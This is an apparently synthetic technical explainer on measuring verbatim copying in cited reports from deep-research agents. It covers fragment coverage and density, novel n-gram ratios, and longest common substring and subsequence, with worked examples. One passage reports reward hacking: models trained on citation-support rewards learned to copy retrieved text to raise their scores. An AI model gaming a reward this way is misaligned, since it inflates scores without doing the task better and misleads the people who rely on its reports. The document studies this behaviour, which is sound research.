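# Measuring how much cited research reports copy from their sources

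## What counts as copying in a report with citations

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Google released Gemini Deep Research in late 2024, and OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025. Both work in a loop of forming queries, reading the results and looking for gaps in what they have found, before writing a report of several pages (*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, 2026).

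Some sentences in these reports come word for word from the pages they cite, and others change only a few words. To count the overlap, researchers compare the report with a source pool, the set of texts it might have copied from. They look for copied fragments, which are runs of consecutive words that appear in the same order in the report and in one text of the pool. This method predates the agents and comes largely from research on automatic summarization, which used it to test whether a system wrote its own summaries or assembled them from the article's phrases. Citations make it harder to decide what counts as copying, because a sentence may link to the text it repeats.

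### How an agent writes a report

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe the process in detail in *DR Tulu*, and they released the code, data and weights of their agent, an eight-billion-parameter model. The agent's context is a single text that initially contains only the instructions and the question, and grows as the agent works. At each step the model picks one of four actions: think (write out a plan or notes), call a tool, answer, or cite. After a tool call, the software runs the search and adds the results to the context as plain text, which the model reads before its next step. A web search returns snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. A browser returns the text of a page, and a search over academic papers returns paragraphs relevant to the query. In their tests, Shao and colleagues allowed ten tool calls per question and took the top ten snippets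 from each search. The model then writes its answer and wraps claims in tags, each with the identifier of the source that should support the claim.

Anything the model copies from its searches comes from the text in its context, which can differ from the text on the web. In these tests, a second model summarized long pages, and the agent read the summaries. A report could therefore copy a summary word for word but share almost no phrases with the page it cites.

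Citations from Shao and colleagues' agent lead to a snippet of the source, while those from commercial systems typically give only the address of a whole page. It can also be unclear how much of the report's text a citation covers. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts claims and their citations from finished reports. Its rule is that a citation at the end of a passage applies to all the uncited sentences before it, since models often cite that way.

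### Rewards, judges and citation scores

Shao and colleagues first trained their model to imitate example reports and then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. For every question, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several reports, and each report receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then makes all the text of the above-average reports more likely, including any copied sentences.

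The number comes from a judge, which can be a person but in training is usually another language model. The judge works through a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. In Shao and colleagues' version it gives every criterion $r_k$ a mark of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score of report $y$ on question $x$ is

$$S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k \, \text{Judge}(r_k, y)}{\sum_{k:\, w_k > 0} w_k}$$

A rubric can give faults negative weights. Suppose it lists two merits with weights 2 and 1, and one fault, irrelevant program code, with weight −1. A report that fully shows the first merit, half shows the second, and contains the code scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5. Shao and colleagues give each question its own rubric and add criteria during training. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) also pairs each training task with rubric criteria.

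*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures of citation quality that later studies adapted. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer has three sentences and only the first has citations. If two of its three citations fully support it, recall is one in three and precision is two in three. A system that cited many pages after every sentence, most of them irrelevant, could have high recall but would have low precision. Citations that support only part of a statement count toward precision if together they support all of it and no single citation does. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence on the benefits of cycling that cites one source for the heart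 and another for cholesterol.

Papers name and define these measures differently. Liu and colleagues' recall is called citation coverage elsewhere. For precision, Shao and colleagues ask their judge only whether the cited text is relevant to the claim. For recall, the judge gives 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it does. They take the harmonic mean of the two marks for each claim and average it over the report. This average makes up 60 percent of the citation reward, and the share of citations that lead to a real entry among the search results makes up the other 40 percent. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so a sentence copied whole from the snippet it cites should get full marks.

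A citation also doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. For the frontier models that Onweller and colleagues tested, more than 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent led to a page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of claims passed a factual check against the page. A claim also fails this check when the judge is uncertain, so the sources may support some of the claims that failed.

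### Five ways to use a source

A cited sentence can quote its source with quotation marks, copy it without them, paraphrase it closely, paraphrase it freely, or synthesize it with other sources. A close paraphrase keeps the source's sentence structure and order and changes only some words. A synthesis combines, compares, or draws a conclusion from several sources to make a statement that no single source makes.

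Suppose that an agent has found this passage (invented, like the sentences that follow):

> The city closed the Harrow Street bridge in March 2019 after inspectors found cracks in two of its main girders. It reopened fourteen months later, and the repair cost twice the original estimate.

The synthesis needs another source, such as a transport report with the sentence "Average bus journeys across the river lengthened by eleven minutes in April 2019 and returned to normal in June 2020."

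| Use of the source | Sentence in the report | Longest copied fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The Harrow Street bridge closed "after inspectors found cracks in two of its main girders." | 10 words |
| Copy without quotation marks | The Harrow Street bridge closed after inspectors found cracks in two of its main girders. | 10 words |
| Close paraphrase | The city shut the bridge on Harrow Street in March 2019, once inspectors had discovered cracks in a pair of its main girders. | 4 words |
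| Free paraphrase | Structural damage put the crossing out of use for more than a year. | 1 word |
| Synthesis | Buses slowed down the month after the bridge closed and recovered the month after it reopened, so the closure probably caused the delays. | 2 words |

The first two sentences have the same words in the same order. Many programs strip punctuation before comparing texts, so they cannot distinguish the quotation from the unmarked copy unless they check for quotation marks separately.

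Close paraphrase causes the opposite problem, because a test for shared wording can miss it. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, a study of long answers written from given passages, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) count only copied fragments of five words or more. They call a sentence copied when at least half of its words are in such fragments. The first two sentences in the table meet that test, since each has ten of its fifteen words in one fragment. The close paraphrase scores zero, although anyone comparing it with the source would see where it came from. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats close paraphrase as the model's own writing. Counting shorter fragments would catch more of it, but would also catch phrases that don't need rewording, such as "in March 2019".

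### A scale of meaning

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) sorts cited text in another way, into five levels. It divides a response into units, usually sentences, and bases the levels on how each unit $u$ relates to $Q$, the set of source quotes that $u$ cites.

| Level | Formal condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | $u = q$, for a single quote $q$ | The unit is the quote. |
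| Quoted | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, and every quote in $Q$ is a substring of $u$ | Marked quotations carry the content, and a few unquoted words join them. |
| Paraphrased | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | New wording, with exactly the same information. |
| Entailed | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | The unit follows from the quotes and may leave things out. |
| Abstractive | $Q \Rightarrow u_{\text{cited}}$, for the cited claims only | The unit may add claims that no quote supports. |

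The double arrow means that each side follows from the other, and the single arrow means that the unit follows from the quotes. A list of search results is extractive. A chatbot's answer without sources is abstractive, since it has no cited claims. Worledge and colleagues say that most earlier research on cited answers aimed for the entailed level, and they guess that commercial search assistants fall around the entailed and abstractive levels. Almost no products gave quoted output, so they created it by instructing GPT-4 to answer in word-for-word quotations, and it put 82 percent of its words inside quotation marks.

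This scale measures meaning, and the bridge sentences show how much its results can differ from a measure of wording. If each citation points to the whole first sentence of the passage, the close paraphrase belongs at the paraphrased level because it keeps all of that sentence's information. The copy without quotation marks drops the date, so it is only entailed, one level closer to the abstractive end, even though two thirds of its words come from the source in a single run. The synthesis is harder to place. Its dates follow from the two sources taken together, but "probably caused" does not strictly follow, so the sentence is abstractive. It would be entailed without that clause.

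Word counts can also mislead, because a sentence can reuse a source's words and still contradict it. "The Harrow Street bridge stayed open after inspectors found cracks in two of its main girders" contradicts the source but contains the same ten-word fragment as the true sentence. Worledge and colleagues point out that measures based on short word sequences do not capture how a text's meaning relates to its source. The copy metrics also use the terms "extractive" and "abstractive", but only to describe wording. Extractive text consists of phrases from the source, and abstractive text consists of new phrases. A report can score as highly abstractive on such a metric and still keep strictly to what its sources state.

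### Credit for words and credit for ideas

A sentence can count as copied even when a link to its source follows it. Writers use citations to credit ideas and quotation marks to credit wording, so readers take a cited sentence without quotation marks for the reporter's own account of what the source contains. This matters even if they don't care about the quality of an agent's prose. If the sentence was copied whole from a company's press release, the company's adjectives look like the finding of someone who weighed the evidence.

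Some copied fragments don't need to be marked as quotations. Names, dates, official titles and the fixed terms of a law have to stay as they are, and a name like "the Harrow Street bridge" is already four words long. A copy rate therefore measures only how much wording a report shares with its sources. Whether that amount is acceptable depends on what the words are and whether the report marks them.

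Reworded ideas also need credit. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work behind 50 research documents that language models had written. The experts judged that 24 percent either paraphrased existing work, with a method that matched it step for step, or borrowed from it significantly. These documents did not acknowledge the originals, and they got past plagiarism detectors. All 50 were proposals for new research, where readers expect originality, so the 24 percent figure does not apply to reports that summarize the web and cite it. But such a report could still have a copy rate near zero and take its whole argument from one uncited article. Worledge and colleagues also link plagiarism to missing citations, roughly matching verbatim, paraphrase and idea plagiarism to the quoted, paraphrased and entailed levels of their scale without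 the citations.

### Why measure it

Copying is worth counting even for someone who does not mind it being unmarked, and one reason is that copied text is easier to check. A reader can search the cited page for a copied sentence, find it in seconds, and then check whether the context changes its meaning. For example, one quoted answer in Worledge and colleagues' tests stated a point of Indian property law, but the cited page was an exam question that listed the statement for students to judge. With reworded text, the reader also has to compare meanings, which took people longer in the human study that Worledge and colleagues ran on their scale.

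Copying can also make a report less useful. In early 2023, Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. It copied statements from sources about biological evolution, and although the citations supported these statements well, they did not answer the question. This failure may be rarer now because a current agent can search again when its results are off topic. But when an agent mostly copies sentences from its sources, the reader still has to work out what they mean together.

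The last reason is that training can raise the copy rate without anyone asking for it. A copied sentence is almost automatically supported by its source, so a reward for supported sentences also rewards copying. When Pham and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on such a reward, the share of copied words in its answers rose from 38.8 to 72.8 percent as the reward climbed toward its maximum. Shao and colleagues, whose agent does search the web, describe copying retrieved text verbatim to raise citation precision as a form of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better). They list it among the forms that a negative criterion in the rubric can suppress.

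## Fragment coverage and density

To calculate a copy rate, a program first has to divide the report into parts that match a source and parts that don't. Many studies do this with a procedure that Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) devised in *NEWSROOM* for news summaries. They collected 1.3 million articles from 38 publishers, with summaries by the publishers' own writers and editors, and used two numbers to measure how much of each summary came straight from its article. Fragment coverage is the share of a text's words that lie in copied fragments, and fragment density also takes account of how long the fragments are. When these measures are applied to cited reports, the report replaces the summary and the source pool replaces the article.

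### Finding the fragments

The procedure goes through the report once, from left to right:

1. Start at the first word of the report.
2. Search the source pool for the longest run of words that matches the report from this word onward.
3. If there is a match, record it as a copied fragment and jump to the first word after it. If the word occurs nowhere in the pool, leave it unmarked and move on by one word.
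4. Repeat from the new position until the report ends.

Computer scientists call this kind of procedure greedy because it takes the longest match at each step without checking whether a shorter one would allow a better match later.

Suppose the pool holds two sources (both invented, like the report):

> Source A: The new tariff raised import prices by six percent in the first year, and most of the cost fell on households rather than on foreign exporters.

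> Source B: Employment in the protected plants grew by two percent before falling back.

> Report: The tariff raised import prices by six percent in the first year, while employment in protected plants grew only briefly.

The report's first word, "the", occurs in both sources, but "the tariff" occurs in neither, since source A has "the new tariff". The first fragment is therefore a single word. From "tariff" to "year", the report matches source A for eleven words. The word "while" is new. "Employment in" is a two-word fragment from source B, which ends because the report leaves out the next "the". "Protected plants grew" is a fragment of three words. "Only" and "briefly" are new. Of the report's 20 words, 17 are in fragments of 1, 11, 2 and 3 words.

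### The two formulas

Write $R$ for the report, $P$ for the source pool, $F(R,P)$ for the fragments that the procedure finds, and $|\cdot|$ for a length in words. Then

$$\text{Coverage}(R,P) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{f \in F(R,P)} |f| \qquad\qquad \text{Density}(R,P) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{f \in F(R,P)} |f|^2$$

Grusky and colleagues give a useful example for testing code. A 10-word summary with fragments of three and four words has a coverage of (3 + 4) / 10 = 0.7 and a density of (9 + 16) / 10 = 2.5. The tariff report has a coverage of 17 / 20 = 0.85 and a density of (1 + 121 + 4 + 9) / 20 = 6.75.

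Because the fragment lengths are squared, density is the average length of the fragment each word of the report belongs to, counting zero for words that belong to none. In the tariff report, the eleven-word fragment alone accounts for 6.05 of the density of 6.75.

Density can't be lower than coverage, because the square of a whole number is never smaller than the number. This gives a quick way to check published values. *LANS* (Alhamadani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports both metrics for summaries from 22 Arabic news outlets, and for three of them density is lower than coverage (0.30 against 0.32 for the Libyan news agency WAL, for example). Those three pairs cannot come from the paper's formulas, so its other values need caution as well.

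Researchers usually give coverage and density together, since two reports can have the same density but very different coverage. A 100-word report with one copied fragment of 20 words has a density of 20² / 100 = 4 and a coverage of 0.2. A 100-word report that consists entirely of copied four-word fragments also has a density of 25 × 4² / 100 = 4, but its coverage is 1.0.

### Details that change the result

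The counts for the tariff report ignore capitals and punctuation. If the program kept capitals, "employment" in the report would no longer match "Employment" in source B, and coverage would fall to 0.80 and density to 6.6. Some programs treat punctuation marks as words. The comma after "year" would then extend the longest fragment to twelve words, and the final full stop would count as a match, giving a coverage of 0.86 and a density of 7.2. These differences are small for a single text, but they could create a false trend if someone changes the software between two measurements.

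The prose in the Newsroom paper is a better guide for writing the program than the pseudocode. As printed, the pseudocode replaces the best match so far only if the new one is at least two words longer, so it never records a one-word fragment. It also collects the fragments in a set, which strictly would count a phrase once even if the report repeats it ten times. Grusky and colleagues define coverage to include every word that lies in a fragment.

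When a report has several sources, searching each one separately is safest, because no fragment can then run from the end of one source into the start of the next. *Multi-News* (Fabbri, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead joined all the sources of a summary into one long text. The results will rarely differ by much, because they differ only if a report contains the last words of one source followed directly by the first words of another.

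### Common words and a minimum length

When a fragment can be a single word, coverage does not depend on word order. Every word in the report that also occurs in the pool belongs to a fragment, even if only by itself, so coverage is the share of the report's words that occur in the pool. For example, the sentence "By the first break, most of the fans in the stadium were cold" has nothing to do with tariffs, but its coverage is 0.62 because eight of its thirteen words occur in sources A and B.

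Content words can mislead in the same way. "Most of the foreign exporters grew before the cost of the new plants fell on households" has a coverage of 1.0, although the claim appears in neither source. Grusky and colleagues introduced density to account for summaries that rearrange an article's words to express ideas the article doesn't contain. Density does distinguish these cases from the tariff report, at 1.4 for the stadium sentence and 2.1 for the exporter sentence, compared with 6.75 for the report.

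In *DESCGEN*, Shi, Joshi and Zettlemoyer (2021) found high coverage together with low density in real data. Their dataset pairs each of 37,000 short descriptions of people, places, fictional characters and other entities with about nine web documents that mention the entity. The low density supports their conclusion that the descriptions rarely copy long phrases. The high coverage is less informative, because the descriptions from Wikipedia average 53 words and their source documents 11,568, so most common words were bound to appear somewhere in the documents. Shi and colleagues had also removed every entity whose description shared fewer than 60 percent of its words with the documents.

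The simplest remedy is a minimum fragment length. The program finds the fragments as before and then ignores the short ones. For the tariff report this gives:

| Minimum length | Fragments counted | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 1, 11, 2, 3 | 0.85 | 6.75 |
| 2 words | 11, 2, 3 | 0.80 | 6.70 |
| 3 words | 11, 3 | 0.70 | 6.50 |
| 5 words | 11 | 0.55 | 6.05 |

Requiring fragments to be at least five words long reduces coverage by about a third overall, and to zero for the sentences about the stadium and the exporters. Coverage therefore needs a minimum fragment length. The minimum is nearly optional for density, which changes much less because squaring the fragment lengths already gives short fragments almost no weight.

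The five-word minimum that Pham and colleagues used is a convention, and it can miss close copying. The second half of the tariff report follows source B closely and leaves out one "the", but with a five-word minimum, source B no longer adds anything to the count. Reporting several minimums avoids depending on a single cutoff. *EvidenT* (2026), which describes an assistant for companies, measures the overlap between answers and documents for phrases of 2, 3, 5 and 10 words, and treats the ten-word figure as the strictest test of exact matching. If coverage is high at two words and close to zero at ten, the report shares vocabulary and stock phrases with its sources. Coverage that is still high at ten words means that whole clauses are the same.

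Some researchers remove the most common words from both texts before comparing them. Alhamadani and colleagues used a list of 1,377 Arabic words for this, and also reduced the remaining words to their base forms. Removing common words prevents stray matches on "the" and "of", but it creates false fragments, because words that were apart in the source become adjacent. Without "the", "in" and similar words, source B and the tariff report both contain the run "employment protected plants grew". The report's coverage would rise to 0.92, partly because of this four-word run, which is in neither original text. Values from texts with common words shouldn't be compared with values from texts without them.

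### Errors in the count

Because the procedure never goes back, it can break a long copied run into pieces. For example, if a report reads "a b c d e" and its source reads "a b x b c d e", where each letter stands for a word, the procedure first takes "a b", the longest match starting at "a", and then takes "c d e". The density is (4 + 9) / 5 = 2.6. If it had taken only "a" first, it could then have matched "b c d e", for a density of (1 + 16) / 5 = 3.4. Coverage is 1.0 in both cases.

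With a minimum fragment length, this can make coverage wrong too. Suppose the minimum is five words, one source begins "In March the bank warned of inflation", another begins "The bank raised rates twice this year", and the report has "In March the bank raised rates twice". The procedure finds "in March the bank" in the first source and then "raised rates twice" in the second. Both are shorter than five words, so coverage is zero, even though the second source contains the five-word run "the bank raised rates twice". A program can avoid the error by marking every word that lies in any shared run of five or more words, wherever the run starts. This gives a coverage of 5 / 7, or 0.71. With more sources, two of them will more often share a phrase like "the bank", which can lead the procedure to split a longer run.

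Small edits affect density far more than coverage. If the tariff report said "by about six percent", the extra word would split the eleven-word fragment into pieces of five and six. Density would drop from 6.75 to 3.6 and coverage only from 0.85 to 0.81, although the clause would still be copied except for one added word. A fall in density can therefore mean that a system has started to write its own sentences or that it changes a word here and there, and someone has to read the text to find out which.

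Density also depends on the absolute length of the copied fragments, not their length relative to the whole text, as Li, Qi and Lau (2022) point out in *PeerSum*. They found that meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer at a scientific conference sums up the other reviewers' opinions of a paper, had lower coverage than summaries in three other datasets with several sources, but longer copied fragments. They suggest that some of these long fragments may be technical terms. Names and fixed terms will also count as copied fragments in research reports. For example, "Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" has five words, so every mention of it meets a five-word minimum. A list of names and terms to leave out would help, though someone has to draw it up for each subject.

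### The normalized variant

The density of a text copied in full equals its length. It is 20 for a 20-word sentence and 300 for a 300-word passage, which makes densities hard to compare across texts. Bommasani and Cardie (2020), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Summarization Datasets*, proposed a version that always lies between 0 and 1. They call it abstractivity, and it runs in the opposite direction, so that 1 means no copying:

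$$\text{ABS}_p(R,P) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{f \in F(R,P)} |f|^p}{|R|^p}$$

The exponent $p$ sets how much extra weight long fragments get. With $p = 1$ the formula is one minus coverage, or 1 − 0.85 = 0.15 for the tariff report. With $p = 2$ it is one minus density divided by the report's length, or 1 − 6.75 / 20 = 0.66.

Bommasani and Cardie tried values of $p$ from 1 to 4 and chose 1. At higher values the length term in the denominator dominates the score, and at 3 and 4 almost every dataset scored close to 1. The problem already appears at 2. Meeting summaries in their data average 314 words and take 82 percent of those words from the transcript, while news headlines average about 10 words and take 67 percent from the article. The meeting summaries score as less abstractive than the headlines with $p = 1$ (0.18 against 0.33) but more abstractive with $p = 2$ (0.995 against 0.862), because even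 a long copied run is short compared with a 314-word summary.

The variant of abstractivity that would normalize density doesn't work well for long texts, and the one that Bommasani and Cardie recommend ignores fragment length. *XL-Sum* (2021), a news dataset in 44 languages, adopted abstractivity as one of its measures. Readers need to know the exponent before they can compare a reported score with others. For research reports, it is clearer to give density alongside plain coverage with a stated minimum fragment length.

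### Values from summarization research

Bommasani and Cardie applied their measure to ten datasets, and their results give an idea of what was normal in summaries written by people. In this table, coverage is one minus their score at $p = 1$, and density is a rough estimate from their score at $p = 2$ and the average summary length.

| Dataset | What the summaries are | Average length (words) | Coverage | Density (estimate) |
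|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Reddit users' summaries of their own posts | 27 | 0.62 | 2 |
| XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 24 | 0.65 | 1 |
| New York Times | Abstracts by library scientists | 46 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Newsroom | Publishers' descriptions of their articles | 40 | 0.81 | 10 |
| AMI | Summaries of meeting transcripts | 314 | 0.82 | 2 |
| MovieScript | Plot summaries from Wikipedia or IMDB | 122 | 0.85 | 2 |
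| CNN/Daily Mail | Bullet points published with the article | 50 | 0.87 | 3 |
| PubMed | Abstracts of biomedical papers | 270 | 0.88 | 5 |

All these values count single words as fragments, which can make coverage high even when little was copied. Wikipedia's film plot summaries have almost as high coverage as the CNN and Daily Mail bullet points, although their writers have little reason to copy from the scripts, which are mostly dialogue. The scripts average 28,000 words, enough to contain the characters' names and nearly every common English word.

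Grusky and colleagues plotted the distribution for each publisher and dataset and judged that CNN/Daily Mail had the highest coverage and density, but the estimate here puts Newsroom's average density at about three times that of CNN/Daily Mail. Both can be right if most Newsroom summaries have low densities and a minority are copied whole. A 40-word summary copied in full has a density of 40, so one such summary in four is enough to bring the average to 10. Bommasani and Cardie found that the most extractive Newsroom summaries were often just the article's opening, which fits this explanation. A median or a histogram is more informative than an average for a metric this skewed.

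Text with very low coverage can still be copied. When Bommasani and Cardie read the most abstractive examples in PeerRead, a dataset of computer science papers, they found that many of the abstracts were English versions of text in another language. A word-for-word translation shares almost no words with its source, so neither coverage nor density can detect it. This matters more for research agents, which can read pages in other languages and report on them in English.

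Among the older datasets, Multi-News is the closest to a cited report. Professional editors summarized between two and ten articles in about 260 words and linked to them. Fabbri and colleagues found its coverage and density similar to those of CNN/Daily Mail. These numbers can't serve as targets for today's agents, which write reports of several pages from dozens of sources. Researchers still use coverage as a cutoff in summarization. *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that discards any summary with a coverage of 0.9 or more as low in quality. Film summaries already average 0.85, so applying that cutoff to long reports without a minimum fragment length would reject a good deal of honest paraphrase.

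## Novel n-grams and longest matches

Coverage and density start from the longest runs of words that a report shares with its sources. The novel n-gram ratio uses sequences of one fixed length instead. An n-gram is any n consecutive words, so "import prices by" is a 3-gram, or trigram. The program moves a window of n words along the report, one word at a time, and looks up each n-gram in the source pool. The ratio is the share of n-grams that it does not find:

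$$\text{Novel}_n(R,P) = \frac{\text{number of } n\text{-grams in } R \text{ that occur in no text of } P}{|R| - n + 1}$$

The scale runs in the opposite direction from coverage, so a high value means little copying.

### From fragments to n-grams

For the tariff report, the ratio follows from the fragment lengths of 1, 11, 2 and 3 words. A fragment of length L contains L − n + 1 n-grams, or none if it is shorter than n. The eleven-word fragment has ten bigrams, the two-word fragment has one and the three-word fragment has two. These fragments account for 13 of the report's 19 bigrams, and the other 6 are novel.

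| n | n-grams in the report | Found in the pool | Novel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 19 | 13 | 6 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 0.56 |

The ratio for single words always equals one minus coverage when coverage has no minimum fragment length, so it has the same weakness with common words. Using longer n-grams avoids that problem but makes the ratio sensitive to small edits, because one changed word makes every n-gram containing it novel. If someone copies a 20-word sentence and changes the tenth word, 5 of the 16 five-word n-grams become novel (31 percent), while coverage with a five-word minimum only falls to 0.95.

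Calculating the ratio from fragments can overcount novel n-grams when the greedy procedure splits a copied run. In the earlier example, where letters stand for words, the procedure split the report "a b c d e" into "a b" and "c d e", so "b c" would count as novel even though the source contains it. Looking up every n-gram directly in the source avoids this error.

### Novel n-grams in news summaries

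*Get To The Point*, by See, Liu and Manning (2017), measured novel n-grams in the output of a news summarizer that could copy words directly from the article. The system's summaries had far fewer novel n-grams than the ones published with the articles, and 35 percent of its sentences were copied whole from the article, compared with 1.3 percent in the published summaries. For each word, the network weighted copying against generating, and in testing it put 83 percent of the weight on copying. Today's language models have no such weight, so researchers have to compare the output with its sources.

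A simpler network without the copying component produced more novel n-grams, but See and colleagues warn that this count includes wrongly copied words and fabrications. One article reported that Nigeria's new president was confident his administration could "thwart criminals", and the simpler network wrote that the administration would "destabilize nigeria's economy". An invented statistic in a cited report would also raise the novelty ratio, so a high ratio is not evidence of good paraphrasing.

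Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used the ratio to compare datasets. They had collected 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary, and wanted to show that a system could not do well on them by copying sentences. The table gives the percentage of novel n-grams in the human-written summaries.

| Dataset | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams |
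|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 16.8 | 54.3 | 72.4 | 80.4 |
| Daily Mail | 17.0 | 53.8 | 72.1 | 80.3 |
| New York Times | 22.6 | 55.6 | 71.9 | 80.2 |
| XSum (BBC) | 35.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 | 98.5 |

The paper's prose gives lower ranges for the three older datasets, such as 63 to 80 percent for 4-grams, which don't match its table. Results also vary between papers. *StructSum* (2020) reports that a summarizer like See and colleagues' copied 51.7 percent of its sentences whole, compared with the 35 percent See and colleagues had found. Differences in training or in how each program matches sentences could explain the gap, and either would be a reason to compare only values from the same program.

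The same definition applies to cited reports, but the values for these summaries do not. The summaries average 23 to 55 words, and each has one source article. A report is compared with dozens of pages, so many more of its n-grams will appear in at least one of them by chance.

### Choices that change the ratio

The choice of n can change which of two writers looks more original. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, compared text from language models with the models' training data. The models' text was less novel than human writing for n above 4 and more novel for smaller n. The study measured overlap with training data rather than with cited pages, but a comparison of two research agents could also reverse as n changes. Publishing results for several values of n would show whether it does.

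How long a match must be to count as evidence depends on what it is meant to prove. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) criticizes a study that used five-word matches to show that models had memorized books. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can easily occur by coincidence, and the usual minimum in memorization research is 50 tokens (the word pieces that a model processes), or about 37 words. That standard is too strict for cited reports. The agent had the source text available while writing, so nobody needs to prove that it knew the text. A 37-word minimum would miss almost every copied sentence, though chance matches still inflate a count of 5-grams.

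Counting n-grams that cross sentence boundaries can make copied text look original. Suppose a long report consists entirely of 20-word sentences, each copied from a different place. For every sentence, 16 5-grams lie inside it and 4 run into the next sentence. Nearly all of those 4 will be novel, so the report's ratio of novel n-grams is about 20 percent for 5-grams and about 45 percent for 10-grams. If the program counts only n-grams within sentences, both ratios fall to zero. This excludes sentences shorter than n words, but that is a smaller problem in research reports.

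A repeated n-gram should count every time it appears, as it does for coverage. If a 1,000-word report names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change 30 times, those mentions account for 3 percent of its 5-grams, but a program that collects the n-grams in a set counts the name only once.

Capitals and punctuation have small effects here, as they do for coverage. The share of novel bigrams in the tariff report rises from 6 of 19 to 7 of 19 if the program keeps capitals, and to 7 of 21 if it treats punctuation marks as words. Cooper also notes that some programs split "don't" into two words, so a match the program counts as five words may be only four to a reader.

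### Substring and subsequence

The longest match is the longest copied fragment, which computer scientists call the longest common substring. Its words must be next to each other in both texts. The words of a longest common subsequence must be in the same order in both texts, but other words can come between them. The longest common substring of the tariff report and source A is 11 words long, from "tariff" to "year". Their longest common subsequence is 12 words long, because it can also include the opening "the" by skipping "new" in the source. These lengths are 0.55 and 0.60 of the report's 20 words.

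Longest common substring and longest common subsequence are both abbreviated LCS, so published values are easy to misread. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (2026) uses LCS for the substring, and *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025) uses it for the subsequence. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) lists the subsequence as a measure of exact match, although a subsequence can have gaps.

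*EDITORS Know Your Style!* treats the longest common substring as a worst-case indicator. Small values usually come from common phrases, and very large ones mean that a model has reproduced a passage. This is useful for cited reports, where one copied paragraph may barely change an average over 5,000 words. A properly marked quotation can also produce a large value, so it helps to print the matching text next to the number.

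The longest common subsequence is better than the longest common substring at finding a copied passage with a few words changed. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a summary that copied a 15-word clause about a supreme court but changed "verdict" to "decision" and "which" to "that". The longest common substring is only 5 words, while the longest common subsequence is 13.

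The longest common subsequence counts only words that appear in the same order in both texts. *Plagiarism Detection using ROUGE and WordNet* (2010) compares "Police killed the gunman" with two other sentences. "Police kill the gunman" shares the three-word subsequence "police the gunman" with it, while "The gunman kill police" shares only "the gunman". The lower score is appropriate here because the meaning has changed, but a writer who copies two clauses and swaps them would also get a lower score.

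Scattered common words cause a bigger problem. In the earlier sentence about cold fans in a stadium, 6 of the 13 words form a subsequence shared with source A, "by the first most of the". Longer sources produce more of these accidental matches. When Dreyer and colleagues made a summarizer avoid its source's phrases, only 4.1 percent of the 4-grams in its summaries of BBC articles appeared in the articles, but the shared subsequence covered 49.8 percent of the summaries' length.

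Joining several sources into one text also makes the result depend on their order. The tariff report's subsequence grows from 12 words to 17 if source A comes before source B, because it can continue with "employment in protected plants grew", but it stays at 12 if B comes first. For long reports, comparing one sentence at a time with short passages from each source avoids most of these problems.

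### Finding matches quickly

Directly comparing a 5,000-word report with a 500,000-word pool of sources would mean checking 2.5 billion pairs of starting positions. For a fixed n, a program can avoid this by storing the pool's n-grams in a lookup table. To find matches of any length, it needs an index of suffixes, where a suffix is the text from a given word to the end of its source.

The simplest such index is a suffix array, which lists all the source's suffixes in alphabetical order. Every run of words in the source begins some suffix, so the program can look it up as in a dictionary. The tariff report ends with "protected plants grew only briefly", which belongs just after "protected plants grew by two percent before falling back" in the sorted list for source B. The longest match is always with one of the two neighbors in the list, and here it is three words. The program finds the phrase's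 place by halving the list at each step, which takes about 19 comparisons for 500,000 suffixes.

A suffix automaton is even faster. It stores the same runs of words in a network of paths, which the program follows as it reads the report once. When the next word continues the current match, the match grows by one. Otherwise the program drops words from the front until a shorter match fits. Merrill and colleagues built an index inspired by genomics that can search for n-grams of any length in time that doesn't grow with the size of the corpus. A pool of web pages is tiny compared with training data, so speed is no reason to avoid these metrics. Unique markers separate the sources in the index.

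These indexes don't help find the longest common subsequence, because it can skip words anywhere. The standard method fills in a grid with a row for each word of the report and a column for each word of the source. Each cell holds the length of the longest common subsequence up to that point. If the cell's two words match, its value is one more than that of the cell diagonally above and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the values directly above and directly to the left. For the report and pool above, the grid would have 2.5 billion cells.

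### A test with light rewording

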